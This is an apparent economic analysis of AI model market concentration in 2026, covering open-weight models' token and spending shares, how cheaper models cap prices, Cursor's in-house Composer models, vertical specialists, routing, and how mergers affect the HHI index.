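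OpenRouter and Vercel run gateways, which give developers access to many companies' models through one API. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that open-weight models handled 78% of its tokens in the week of 23 November, up from 31% a year earlier. OpenRouter's public rankings had put the share at about 69% in the middle of the year. On Vercel's gateway, the share reached 56% in August (Kitson, 2026, *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*). In an index by the software company Databricks, the share rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November (Blake, 2026, *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*).

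The table's last column gives the average price of a closed token divided by that of an open-weight token. For the two gateways, this ratio is calculated from the shares.

| Whose use | Date | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Price ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American enterprises (Menlo's estimate) | September 2026 | 19% | 4% | 5.4 |
| Databricks customers | November 2026 | 31% | not given | not given |
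| Vercel customers | August 2026 | 56% | 14% | 7.8 |
| OpenRouter users | Late November 2026 | 78% | just over 25% | about 10 |

OpenRouter warns that it "isn't the whole market". It attracts people who want to compare models and switch between them, while a company that is happy with one lab usually buys from that lab or through its cloud provider instead. *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025) reports that OpenRouter had more than 5 million developers by late 2025 but handled only about 1 trillion tokens a day, compared with 8.6 trillion on OpenAI's API alone.

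Agents raise the token share further. The average agent request on OpenRouter in October contained 86,200 tokens, about 24 times as many as a request from a person, because an agent sends its instructions and files back to the model at every step. A few developers running agents on a cheap model can therefore use more tokens than thousands of chatbot users.

Vercel's customers are mostly software teams that build websites and applications. Many already mix models, and the heaviest workloads use more than 30 on average, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway production index*. In June, when open-weight models had 29% of the gateway's tokens, only about one in eight of its enterprise customers ran one in production, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, called enterprise adoption "still early"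 in a post quoted in Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026).

Vercel's method counts only four open-weight labs, all Chinese, so it leaves out spending on Llama and other American open-weight models. It also values every request at the developer's list price, which overstates spending when a large customer has negotiated a discount.

Databricks' index probably reflects ordinary corporate use more closely, since it covers thousands of enterprises. But Databricks calculates the open-weight share only from models it hosts, which leaves out traffic its customers send to outside providers. The rise since July still suggests that Menlo's September figure is out of date. By October, Vercel's open-weight share had passed 70%, according to heise online (2026).

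### Are the leaders losing sales?

Until the summer, open-weight models handled a lot of work but earned almost no revenue. Their share of spending on Vercel's gateway stayed under 4% from April to June, then rose to 8.6% in July and 14% in August. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) attributes more than 90% of July's increase to Moonshot and Z.ai, whose new models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's. DeepSeek became the second-largest lab by tokens in July, but its share of spending barely changed.

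Google accounted for most of the share the big labs lost on Vercel. Anthropic still took 65% of spending in July and 64% in August. If open-weight models mainly weaken the third-placed lab, they can take revenue from the leading group without making the market much less concentrated.

Anthropic's share of spending on coding through OpenRouter fell from a peak of 76% in January to 39% by November, according to the Chinese technology site ifanr. The combined share of Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek rose from 4% to 34% in a year. This is the best evidence so far that open-weight models can win lucrative work, although it comes from the customers who find switching easiest.

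Even on OpenRouter, the closed labs' revenue has grown while their share has fallen. Total spending on the platform grew 8.4-fold between early January and late November, and closed models still get nearly three-quarters of it. Their revenue there must therefore have grown at least sixfold, even if they received all the spending in January. If coding spending grew at the same rate as the total, Anthropic's coding revenue on the platform more than quadrupled.

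That protection depends on growth, because a lab that loses share in a market that has stopped growing also loses revenue. Weekly spending on OpenRouter fell after early October and did not pass its earlier level until the week of 23 November, according to 东方财富网's *Token都花在哪儿了？* (2026).

### How a cheaper model limits a price

An open-weight model can also affect a lab that never loses a customer to it. A buyer will pay extra for a closed model only up to the value of its better results plus the cost of switching away from it. For one task, the highest price worth paying is

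$$P_{\max} = p_o + (s_c - s_o)L + S$$

where *p*ₒ is the price of an attempt with the open-weight model, *s*꜀ and *s*ₒ are the chances that the closed and open-weight models succeed, *L* is what a failure costs the buyer, and *S* is the switching cost spread over all the tasks the buyer would move.

In an invented example with no switching cost, an open-weight model costs $0.20 per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time, while a closed model costs $1.00 and succeeds 92% of the time. The closed model costs $0.80 more per attempt and prevents 12 failures in every 100 attempts, so it is cheaper overall only if a failure costs more than $0.80 ÷ 0.12, or about $6.67.

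| Cost of a failure | Highest price worth paying for the closed model | Better choice at $1.00 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $0.32 | Open-weight |
| $6.67 | $1.00 | Equal |
| $20 | $2.60 | Closed |
| $100 | $12.20 | Closed |

A wrongly sorted email might cost a dollar to fix, while a bug in a payment system can easily cost more than a hundred. The same open-weight model therefore sets a low cap on what the leading providers can charge for sorting email and a very high cap on what they can charge for writing payment software.

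Improving an open-weight model's quality lowers the ceiling much more than cutting its price does. If the developer halves the price to $0.10, the ceiling drops by $0.10 in every row. If it instead raises the success rate from 80% to 88%, the ceiling for a task with a $20 failure drops from $2.60 to $1.00. This may be why the average closed price hardly moved while open-weight prices fell by two-thirds, and why Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 won more revenue than far cheaper models.

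Buyers can also combine the two models, which reduces a lab's revenue even if its price stays the same. Suppose software tests catch every failure. The buyer tries the open-weight model first and sends the closed model only the 20% of tasks that fail. The average cost is $0.20 + 0.20 × $1.00 = $0.40 per task. Even if the closed model fails on the same tasks as before, the overall success rate is still 92%. The buyer gets the closed model's results for 40% of the cost, and the lab's revenue falls by 80%. The saving disappears when only an expert can tell whether an answer is right, because checking then costs more than either model.

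### Do the leaders' prices look capped?

The average price that Ramp's customers paid per million tokens fell by 21% in a month, according to Kharazian. This suggests that the cap on prices is falling, although the most expensive models, Anthropic's Opus and Fable and OpenAI's Sol and Astra, increased their share of spending from 67.7% in September to 69.5% in October.

The two figures are compatible because an average price can fall without any seller cutting a price. A company that buys a million tokens at $1.00 and then adds a million at $0.10 for a simpler job lowers its average price to $0.55. The average price on Vercel's gateway fell by 13.6% in July, but Vercel calculates that it would have stayed about level if customers had kept June's mix of models.

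OpenRouter has broken down a much larger fall. Its average price per paid token went from $0.88 in early January to $0.14 in late November, a drop of 84%. 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026) gives the main causes, as points of the 84:

- reuse of cached input, 33 points
- a shift to open-weight models, 28 points
- a larger share of input tokens, which cost less than output, 16 points
- cheaper new models, about 3 points

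With caching, a provider stores its work on text it has processed, so it costs less for an agent to send the same files again. An uncached input token costs nearly eight times as much as a cached one on OpenRouter. The cached share of agents' input rose from 55% to 91% during the year. Most of this saving comes from better engineering, though competition is probably part of the reason providers pass it on to customers.

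Customers saved money by moving to open-weight models, but neither those savings nor list prices show that the closed labs cut prices to keep them. The Stochastic Parrot's *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (2026), an automated analysis of 358 models in OpenRouter's catalogue, found closed models a median 5.6 times as expensive as open-weight ones, with no measurable change in the gap since 2023. Its evidence on the trend is weak, because the confidence interval runs from the gap shrinking by about 23% a year to growing by about 86% a year, and the analysis weights all models equally regardless of how much they are used.

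OpenAI's pricing is consistent with open-weight models capping the prices of its cheaper models but leaving it much freer to price its best ones. Press reports of its recovery noted that it cut prices aggressively in the third quarter. Yet in September it launched Astra at twice the price per token of GPT-5.6 Sol. Kitson reports that within two days Astra accounted for a third of all spending on OpenAI's models through Vercel's gateway, although buyers could have chosen a cheaper OpenAI model or one of dozens of open-weight models.

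Anthropic's customers were more sensitive to price, but they most often switched to another Anthropic model. Opus 5 costs about half as much per token as Fable 5. In August, nine in ten teams using Fable 5 on Vercel's gateway reduced their use of it, and more of them moved to Opus 5 than to any other model. Fable 5's share of spending fell from 13.2% to 4.9%, while Anthropic's total share hardly changed. Anthropic may have priced Opus 5 with open-weight models in mind, but the data can't show that.

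The average Anthropic token on Vercel's gateway cost 3.4 times as much as other labs' tokens in June and 4.4 times as much in July. Vercel notes that customers can change models by editing one line, so switching costs can't explain much of the difference, and customers must think the results are worth the higher price.

Patience argues that open-weight models "don't need to win market share to set the price". If they were holding down prices across the market, we would expect the leaders' margins to fall. Anthropic spent a larger share of its revenue on compute in the third quarter, but it blamed expensive short-term compute rather than lower prices. It still told investors that it had an adjusted operating margin of 11% that quarter, which leaves out some of the costs behind its reported operating loss. *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price*, a 2026 PitchBook note, attributes the company's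 success to value rather than price. Margins so far neither confirm nor rule out a general cap on prices.

Lower prices may hurt labs' revenue more if they stop bringing in new work. Economists measure this with elasticity, the percentage rise in use divided by the percentage fall in price. On OpenRouter, elasticity fell from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.2 in the fourth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026). A 10% price cut raises total spending by about 40% at an elasticity of 5.5, but by less than 1% at 1.2. Both figures probably overstate the effect of price, since use was growing quickly for other reasons, but the decline suggests that labs are less likely to make up for lower prices with higher volume.

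### Will buyers keep paying for the best model?

In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) argues that open-weight developers are always catching up because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. Once an open-weight model can do a task, the cost of that task falls dramatically, but by then the leaders are selling models for more valuable tasks. Lambert himself still pays for closed models, although he is one of the best-known advocates of open ones.

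The ceiling formula shows why a temporary lead can be so profitable. Suppose a new task is worth $50 to a buyer, and the closed model completes it 60% of the time but the open-weight model only 5%. With the open-weight price still at $0.20, the buyer would pay up to $0.20 + 0.55 × $50 = $27.70 for an attempt with the closed model. When the open-weight model reaches 55%, that ceiling drops to $2.70. If the open-weight model takes a few months to catch up, the closed lab can charge close to the higher price during that time, unless another closed lab matches it sooner.

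The opposing view is that most companies have little work of this kind. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* lists routine coding, summaries, data extraction and customer service as jobs that cheaper models can already do. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, says such models can cost up to 50 times less, and an unnamed AI investor predicts that open-weight models will eventually handle 95% of enterprise queries.

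Under that forecast, the closed labs would still earn a good deal of money. If every query used the same number of tokens, the 5% of queries still going to closed models would bring in about 22% of spending at Menlo's average prices. That share depends heavily on the price gap. On OpenRouter, Claude Opus 5.5 costs about $0.59 per million tokens and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash about $0.02, after caching discounts. At those prices, the closed labs would keep about 61% of spending.

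Lambert's argument fits the spending data better so far, but Ramp's breakdown by department gives some reason to doubt that this will last. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October, but their spending had fallen from its summer peak. Customer service's share grew from 0.8% in June to 13.3%. Kharazian thinks work like this suits cheaper, faster models. If most new demand comes from jobs like answering customers, better frontier models will bring in less extra revenue than they did when programmers were the main buyers.

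However, customers who want cheap tokens do not always choose open-weight models. GPT-5-Nano, a small closed model and the cheapest in OpenAI's GPT-5 family, accounted for 85% of the tokens OpenAI added on Vercel's gateway in July. Anthropic's cheapest model there, Haiku 4.5, costs about four times as much per token as Nano, so customers who want very cheap tokens have to use another provider.

Habit may also protect the leaders. Lambert thinks companies change models less often than the news suggests, because many set one up and leave it alone if it works well enough. OpenRouter's data partly support this, as about 60% of organisations gave most of their work to one model. But its paying accounts used an average of 4.6 models in November, up from 3.2 in January.

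### What competing hosts leave the developer

Companies that host an open-weight model usually pay nothing towards its training, so competition between them pushes its price towards the cost of running it.

Competition from other hosts lowers prices for buyers but makes it harder for an open-weight developer to recover its training costs. As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer spends $500 million training a model that costs $0.08 per million tokens to run, and expects to sell 10 quadrillion tokens. Recovering the training cost adds $0.05 per million, so the developer has to charge at least $0.13. A host that didn't pay for the training can charge $0.09 and make a profit. If the developer matches that price, it recovers only $100 million of its $500 million, even if it keeps every customer. Any developer whose model others can host freely has the same problem.

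The number of hosts on OpenRouter grew from 78 to 131 during the year, and 50 of them offer DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Their prices for it run from $0.0064 to $0.107 per million tokens, a 17-fold range for identical weights. ifanr explains that hosts differ in speed, in how often they can reuse cached text and in how reliably an agent can call other software through them. Some also promise not to keep customers' data. Accounts that require this promise made up 22% of spending on OpenRouter, up from 9% a year earlier. A cautious company may be willing to pay more than the lowest price, so hosting isn't a pure commodity.

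These differences give developers some room to earn money from their own models. DeepSeek is unusually efficient at hosting and serves 99% of agents' input from its cache. Moonshot charges much more for Kimi K3 because the model does harder work, though part of the price covers the running costs of an unusually large model. Neither advantage is secure. Vercel finds that its customers aren't loyal to particular open-weight labs, and DeepSeek's share of open-weight tokens on OpenRouter fell to 17% in March before recovering to 65% in November.

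Some of the lowest prices may not last. PitchBook estimates that the cheapest tokens sell for less than they cost to serve, with lenders covering the difference. If that lending stopped, hosts would have to raise their prices or close. The effect on the leading labs would be small for difficult work, where the open-weight model's price is only a minor part of the ceiling on what they can charge, and larger for routine work.

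Hosting also means that open-weight sales do less to fund future competition. Part of what a business pays Anthropic for Claude can go towards training the next Claude, but Moonshot may get nothing when a business pays an independent host for Kimi. Menlo's 4% is therefore an upper limit on the share of American enterprise model spending that reaches the companies training open-weight models.

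## Can vertical specialists displace general model providers?

Vertical specialists can win customers from the frontier labs, but many buy their models from those labs, so their growth often adds to the labs' revenue. A specialist displaces a lab only where it uses its own model. In coding, the largest market for AI applications, Cursor did this for part of its work. Its advantage was mainly price, and newer general models eroded that advantage within months.

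### Reselling, adapting or building a model

Many specialists resell a frontier model inside their own product. They write its instructions, connect it to the customer's files, check its output and pay its developer for every token. Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, started this way with OpenAI's models.

Other specialists take an open-weight model and train it further on examples from their field. They pay for computing and perhaps a licence, but they pay the frontier labs nothing for the tasks the adapted model handles. A few train a model from scratch, which costs the most. Bloomberg did so in 2023 with BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter finance model trained partly on the company's own archive.

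Suppose a law firm pays a specialist reseller $100 a month, and the specialist spends $40 of it on Anthropic's API. If the firm would not otherwise have bought any AI, Anthropic gains $40. If the firm would otherwise have paid Anthropic $100 for its own application, Anthropic loses $60 but still supplies the model. Anthropic loses the whole sale only if the specialist entirely replaces Claude with an adapted model or one it built itself, and a specialist that switches may still buy Claude for its hardest tasks.

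### Independent coding companies grew and lost share

Menlo Ventures estimates that American enterprises spend $34.0 billion a year on AI coding tools, 44% of their total spending on AI applications. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex account for $24.0 billion of it, up from about $1 billion a year earlier (Rojas, 2026, *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*). Spending on tools from independent companies such as Cursor, Cognition and Factory grew 2.9-fold to $10.1 billion.

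The independents must therefore have earned about $3.5 billion the year before. Their revenue nearly tripled, but their market share fell from roughly 78% to 30%. The two labs took $23 billion of about $30 billion in new spending.

The labs' true share is higher than 70%, because independents pay part of their revenue to the labs. If they paid out half of it, Anthropic, OpenAI and other model suppliers would receive about $29 billion of the $34 billion, or 85%. The actual fraction is unknown, but Cursor's was once very high.

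### When the supplier is also a competitor

Cursor sells a code editor that lets programmers choose among several AI models. Sacra estimates that Cursor's annualised revenue rose from $1.2 billion at the end of 2025 to $4 billion in May 2026. Yet in the quarter ending in January its gross margin was minus 23%, according to The Information, meaning it spent $1.23 on the direct costs of serving customers for every dollar of revenue.

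Cursor was an important customer for Anthropic before the two became competitors. Amplifying mentions reports that Cursor at one point provided 40 to 50% of Anthropic's revenue. If that is right, it can only describe an early period, because by the end of 2025 Cursor's direct costs were running at about $1.5 billion a year, a third of Anthropic's revenue for that year, and not all of it went to Anthropic.

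The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) points out that Anthropic and OpenAI also sell cheap flat-rate plans for their own coding agents, which limits what Cursor can charge. Suppose a programmer uses $60 of tokens a month at API prices. Running its models cost Anthropic about 60 cents per dollar of API sales in 2025. At that rate, a lab would spend $36 on the programmer and could sell a $40 subscription while still covering its running costs. Cursor would have to pay $60 for the same tokens and would lose $20 at that price.

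Economists call this a margin squeeze. It happens whenever the lab's retail price is above its own running cost but below the wholesale price its competitor pays:

$$\text{lab's running cost} < \text{retail price} < \text{API price}$$

In this example, the lab makes $24 when the programmer uses its model through Cursor and only $4 when the programmer subscribes directly, so in the short run it would rather the programmer stayed with Cursor. The low subscription price makes more sense as a way to keep the programmer from choosing another lab's agent. Competition between Claude Code and Codex can therefore hurt Cursor even if neither lab is targeting it.

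### How Cursor built its own models

Cursor released its first in-house model, Composer, in October 2025. It wrote code about four times as fast as models of similar ability, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were more capable, according to TechTalks' *Why Cursor’s custom coding LLM challenges AI giants* (2025). According to Amplifying, the growth of Claude Code led Cursor to push harder for its own models in January 2026. Tessl reports that Cognition's Windsurf, a competing editor, was also moving to in-house models.

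The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, explains how the company adapted Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of which are used for each token. Cursor chose it after comparing candidate models on several measures, including how well they predicted code in Cursor's own codebase and how efficiently the company could run them.

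Cursor then trained the model in two stages. The first used a large dataset, mostly code, to teach it more about programming. In a trial on a smaller Qwen model, versions that predicted code better after the first stage also did better in the second.

The second stage was reinforcement learning, the kind of trial-and-error training that DeepSeek used for R1. Composer attempted each problem several times inside a simulated Cursor session, with the same tools that customers' agents use. Cursor rewarded working code, brevity and good programming style. It penalised extra steps more heavily on easy tasks than on long ones, so the model learned to answer simple requests quickly. Composer also learned to summarise its progress when a task involved more text than it could process at once.

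This took far more than a file of examples, because Cursor ran the practice sessions on clusters that could each manage hundreds of thousands of virtual machines. A small legal or medical software company would struggle to build anything similar, and would also need an automatic way to check whether answers were right.

The table gives the percentage scores from the technical report. Cursor ran the tests itself, except for Opus 4.6's Terminal-Bench score, which comes from a public leaderboard.

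| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | 61.3 | 58.2 | 63.9 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 61.7 | 58.0 | 66.5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.7 | 75.8 | 76.8 |

Specialised training added 25 points on CursorBench, 14 on Terminal-Bench and 9 on SWE-bench Multilingual. The SWE-bench Multilingual gain almost disappears if the baseline is the 73.0 that Moonshot reported for Kimi.

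CursorBench is Cursor's own test, made from its engineers' real coding sessions, so Composer had trained on very similar work, which is partly the point of a specialist model. CursorBench requests are short and vague, with a median length of 390 characters, and the median solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 on two SWE-bench tests. The large gain may reflect skill at customers' work that public tests don't measure, but outsiders can't check this because Cursor writes and runs the test.

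When Cursor launched Composer 2 in March 2026, it didn't mention that it was using Moonshot's Kimi model, and it acknowledged this only after others noticed. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Moonshot then said Cursor was using the model through the hosting company Fireworks under an authorised commercial partnership. Cursor still depended on outside suppliers, but no longer only on the companies whose coding agents competed with its own.

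### How far Composer replaced bought models

Composer was already the second most popular model on Cursor when version 2 came out, according to Constellation Research, and 80% of users worked with at least two families of models. These figures suggest that customers used Composer for some tasks and bought models from other providers for the rest, though popularity doesn't measure a model's share of tokens or spending.

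Cursor had also reached a slight gross profit by April 2026, which The Next Web (2026) credits to Composer and to cheaper outside models. The Information warns that some start-ups record part of their AI running costs as marketing, which makes gross margins look better without reducing losses.

Composer 2.5 followed in May, built on the same Kimi model. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Cursor trained it on 25 times as many artificial tasks as its predecessor and added written feedback during training, for example to suggest a better tool after the model had chosen the wrong one. The article also gives results from an independent coding index run by Artificial Analysis, on which Cursor's agent with Composer 2.5 scored 63, behind Claude Code with Opus 4.7 at 67 and Codex with GPT-5.5 at 65. Cursor's agent cost $0.44 per task, compared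 with $4.14 for Claude Code.

Part of that saving disappears when programmers reject the cheaper model's code. Gergely examined Cursor's usage data in *The Pulse* and found that Opus 4.7 cost nearly 10 times as much as Composer 2.5 per request, but only about 5 times as much per line of accepted code. Cursor published the figures and benefits if Composer looks cheap, but a fivefold price difference would still be large.

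### The advantage faded with the next general models

Composer 2.5 came within two points of the best general model on CursorBench at about a twentieth of the price. But weeks later Anthropic released Fable 5, which scored almost ten points higher than Composer.

The table uses the scores and costs per task that Cursor published for versions 3.1 (Cursor, 2026) and 3.2 of the test. The last column treats each score as a success rate and applies the earlier rule for choosing between a cheap model and a better one. It shows how much a failed task must cost before some general closed model is the better buy. For GPT-5.5, which cost $4.37 per task and scored 64.3%, this threshold is ($4.37 − $0.55) ÷ (0.643 − 0.632), or about $350.

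| Models available | Composer 2.5 | Highest general score | Break-even cost of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Fable 5 | 63.2% at $0.55 | Opus 4.7, 64.8% | about $350 (GPT-5.5) |
| After Fable 5 | 63.2% at $0.55 | Fable 5, 72.9% | about $120 (Fable 5, medium effort) |
| After Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 | 56.1% at $0.44 | Fable 5, 70.5% | about $28 (GPT-5.6 Terra) |

The first break-even figure is very uncertain because it depends on a one-point difference, but the direction of change is clear. In May, a general model was worth its higher price only where a mistake was expensive. By the summer, it was worth paying for if a failure would set a programmer back perhaps half an hour. The comparison leaves out Grok 4.5 because its developers had accidentally trained it on part of Cursor's codebase.

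Kimi K3, an open-weight model without Cursor's training, also outperformed Composer 2.5. It scored 60.8% on version 3.2, almost five points more, but cost six times as much per task. Even if a specialist successfully adapts one base model, the next base model can overtake it.

By November, Cursor no longer listed Composer in its results for version 4.1. On that version, Anthropic's small Haiku 5.5 scored 45.2% at $0.56 per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored at most 40.9%. Sol had beaten Composer 2.5 by 11 points on version 3.2. The tasks had changed, so the comparison is indirect, but it suggests that a cheap general model would now beat Composer 2.5 at a similar price.

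Cursor itself moved towards a general model. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* describes training that model with SpaceXAI, the AI business of SpaceX, on trillions of tokens of Cursor data together with scientific and office work. It was Cursor's first model intended for more than software engineering. Cursor also planned to keep releasing models of Composer's size, so it hadn't given up on cheap specialist models.

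Specialised models in finance, medicine and law have struggled to compete with general models. BloombergGPT scored 43% on ConvFinQA, a test of questions about financial reports, while GPT-4 scored 76% without special training in finance. In 2023, Google's Med-PaLM 2 reached 86.5% on questions like those in the American medical licensing exam. Later that year, Microsoft researchers got 90.2% from GPT-4 by improving the prompts, without medical retraining.

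OpenAI trained a case-law model with Harvey, a legal AI company, and reported in 2024 that lawyers preferred its answers to GPT-4's in 97% of comparisons. In May 2025 Harvey said that seven general models had beaten its own system's original score on its legal test, and it added models from Anthropic and Google. Customising an older model had helped, but newer general models improved faster.

### What private data and customers can protect

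Madrona's *Frontier No More?* argues that the model matters less than the data and software around it. A security company that has handled ten thousand real incidents, for example, has records that a general lab can't reproduce in a few weeks. It can use them to train whichever model is best this quarter, then train a better one later. Madrona is a venture firm, so it has a financial interest in believing that start-ups can survive competition from the labs.

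Data protects a specialist, but less so when its suppliers sell to the same kind of customer. Cursor, for example, used real users' reactions as a training signal and could release improved versions several times a day, according to its description of *Composer*. Its suppliers Anthropic and OpenAI couldn't see those reactions, but they had millions of coding sessions from their own agents.

Menlo's figures suggest that existing customers and systems matter too. Established software companies have only 4% of the AI coding market, but 91% in IT, 88% in data science and 68% in human resources. They already hold the records and accounts that an AI agent needs in those fields. This can stop a lab from taking their customers, but the lab may still supply the model, so their market share isn't evidence of lower concentration among model developers.

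**Law.** Harvey and its competitor Legora sell directly to law firms but build mainly on models they buy from general labs. Menlo reports that both have rebuilt contract review around agents, which use more tokens than chatbots. Their growth is likely to increase demand for frontier models. The most useful training documents belong to law firms and their clients, who often forbid suppliers to train on them for anyone else's benefit. Publishers control much of the legal research material, and Harvey had to make a deal with LexisNexis to use its content.

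Confidentiality rules slow down both general labs and specialists. Anthropic released legal tools for its Cowork agent in early 2026, so Harvey and Legora now compete with one of their suppliers, as Cursor did.

Menlo estimates that companies other than the leading labs sell $3.7 billion of AI applications to healthcare enterprises a year. Abridge, which turns recorded consultations into medical notes, uses its own models alongside ones it buys. It sells to hospitals, which usually keep patient records in another company's software, often Epic's. In 2025, Epic announced its own note-writing tool, using Microsoft's technology. A specialist can therefore lose customers to the company that controls the record system, even if no frontier lab sells directly to hospitals.

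Privacy law limits how anyone can use patient data, and tools that influence treatment may need regulators' approval. Companies that know the field have an advantage in meeting these rules, but OpenAI and Anthropic can meet them too. Both launched products for healthcare organisations in January 2026.

Intercom first built Fin, its customer service agent, on OpenAI's models and moved it to Anthropic's Claude in 2024. Intercom's business clients own the conversations with their customers, but Intercom runs the software that handles them and can see whether an answer solved the problem. This gives Intercom a quick training signal, much like a test that shows whether code works.

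Intercom has charged 99 cents for each conversation Fin resolves, however many tokens it uses. If Intercom can resolve the same conversations with a cheaper model, it keeps the saving. Many customer service questions are also routine, so an extra point of accuracy is worth less than in surgery or litigation. Customer service looks like the easiest of the three fields for adapted open-weight models to take work from the frontier labs. Its share of AI spending is rising quickly, according to Ramp's data.

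### When does training in-house pay?

Consider a specialist that spends $200 million a year on bought models. An in-house model would save 60% of that but cost $80 million a year to train. The yearly gain is

$$\text{gain} = sA - T = 0.60 \times 200 - 80 = 40$$

where *A* is the API spending in millions of dollars, *s* the fraction saved after paying to run the new model, and *T* the cost of training. The specialist gains $40 million a year.

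The result reverses if the company has to retrain for each new base model and this doubles the training cost.

| Yearly API spending | Saved at 60% | Training cost | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $120 million | $80 million | $40 million |
| $200 million | $120 million | $160 million | −$40 million |
| $400 million | $240 million | $160 million | $80 million |

The company needs API spending of at least $133 million to break even on a training cost of $80 million, or $267 million if training costs $160 million. Larger specialists can therefore justify training their own models more easily, and if they all did, smaller ones would struggle more to match their prices. In-house models could take work from the labs and still leave each industry with one or two large specialists.

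Doubling is plausible for a company that wants to stay near the frontier. Cursor says its own training accounted for 85% of the computing used for Composer 2.5, and the Kimi base accounted for the rest. The company could reuse its data and practice tasks with a newer base, but it would have to repeat much of that training.

A lab can also erase the saving from training in-house by cutting its price. In the first row of the table, the in-house option costs $160 million, with $80 million for training and $80 million to do the work. If the second $80 million is all for running the specialist's own model, a 20% discount from the lab brings the cost of buying down to the same $160 million. A lab that spends 60 cents to serve each dollar of sales at the old price could offer this discount and still make $40 million on the account. Being able to train a model may therefore save a specialist money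 even if it never trains one, as long as the lab believes it would.

### Playing suppliers off against each other

Specialists can bargain more cheaply with model providers by using a router, which is software that sends each request to one of several models based on the task's difficulty, the price and each model's record on similar work. In *Beyond Monoliths*, Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) propose a system in which independent "judge" models measure what each model is good at and routers use the results. They argue that this would help small developers, because users wouldn't have to find a specialist model themselves. Several of the researchers work for Martian, which develops routers.

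One argument for specialisation uses the economist David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, which explains why even someone who is better at every job should concentrate on some of them. The analogy is weaker than it looks because a lab can run many copies of its best model at once, while a person has limited time. Specialist models therefore gain from routing only if they do better work or use less computing.

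The argument that specialists can bargain for lower prices is stronger. Suppose a specialist buys $200 million of tokens from one lab, and serving that work costs the lab $120 million, leaving it a profit of $80 million. If the specialist could move $60 million of its spending elsewhere, the lab would lose $24 million of that profit, so it would be better off keeping the work by offering any discount below 12% on the whole account. If the specialist could move everything, that limit would rise to 40%. The discount depends on how much of the work another model could do, even if the specialist never moves any of it.

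Labs have reason to compete for a place in popular applications, because many people use whichever model an application suggests. Palazzolo, in *The Power of Defaults*, describes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google courting developers for this reason. But she notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were mostly holding their prices steady, which made customers such as Cursor uncomfortable. Routing requests among models evidently didn't give those customers enough power to force general price cuts, though private discounts could have gone unnoticed.

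A specialist with several suppliers is also safer when one of them fails. Madrona recounts that a government export order took Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline in June 2026. An application that could switch models could keep working, perhaps with worse results. The best supplier also changes over time. Cursor told Gergely that its customers hardly used Google's Gemini models, yet Gemini 4 Neon led CursorBench in November with 65.4%, ahead of Fable 5.2 at 61.3%.

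A router that only moves work among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can lower prices and change which lab leads without reducing their combined share. To reduce that share, it has to send work to open-weight models, in-house models or smaller labs, and it has to remain neutral. *SpaceX x Cursor* (Granda, April 2026) called the freedom to choose any model Cursor's strongest protection and warned that a sale to SpaceX could push its users towards Grok. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August.

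## How does an acquisition differ from competitive entry?

Competitive entry adds an independent seller to a market. An acquisition changes who owns existing sellers, so it can't increase their number, but it can increase competition if it turns a weak seller into a strong one. SpaceX's purchase of Cursor is the best test of this in AI so far. SpaceX's Grok models have gained business customers since the purchase, but not yet enough spending to reduce concentration.

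### What entry and mergers do to the index

A horizontal merger joins two companies that sell the same kind of product, such as two model developers. A vertical merger joins companies at different stages of a supply chain, such as a developer of models and a coding-tool company that pays to use them.

On Menlo's 2026 figures for API spending, the HHI is 4,067. Suppose a new lab wins a fraction *e* of this market and takes it evenly, so that every existing firm loses the same fraction of its share. The index becomes

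$$\text{HHI}_{\text{new}} = (1-e)^2 \times \text{HHI}_{\text{old}} + (100e)^2$$

An entrant that wins a 10% share lowers the index from 4,067 to about 3,394 (0.81 × 4,067 + 100). A merger of two firms with shares *a* and *b* raises the index by 2*ab*, because it replaces *a*² + *b*² with (*a* + *b*)². A merger of Anthropic (55%) and Google (9%) would raise it by 990 points.

| Event | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Entrant | HHI |
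|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 55 | 31 | 9 | none | 4,067 |
| Entrant takes 10% evenly | 49.5 | 27.9 | 8.1 | 10 | 3,394 |
| Entrant takes 10 points from Anthropic | 45 | 31 | 9 | 10 | 3,167 |
| Entrant takes 5 points from Google and 5 from smaller firms | 55 | 31 | 4 | 10 | 4,102 |
| OpenAI and Google merge | 55 | 40 | merged | none | 4,625 |
| Anthropic and Google merge | 64 | 31 | merged | none | 5,057 |
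| Anthropic buys an application company | 55 | 31 | 9 | none | 4,067 |

Entry slightly raises the index in the fourth row because the entrant takes its customers from the weakest sellers. In the last row nothing changes at first, because the application company doesn't sell models.

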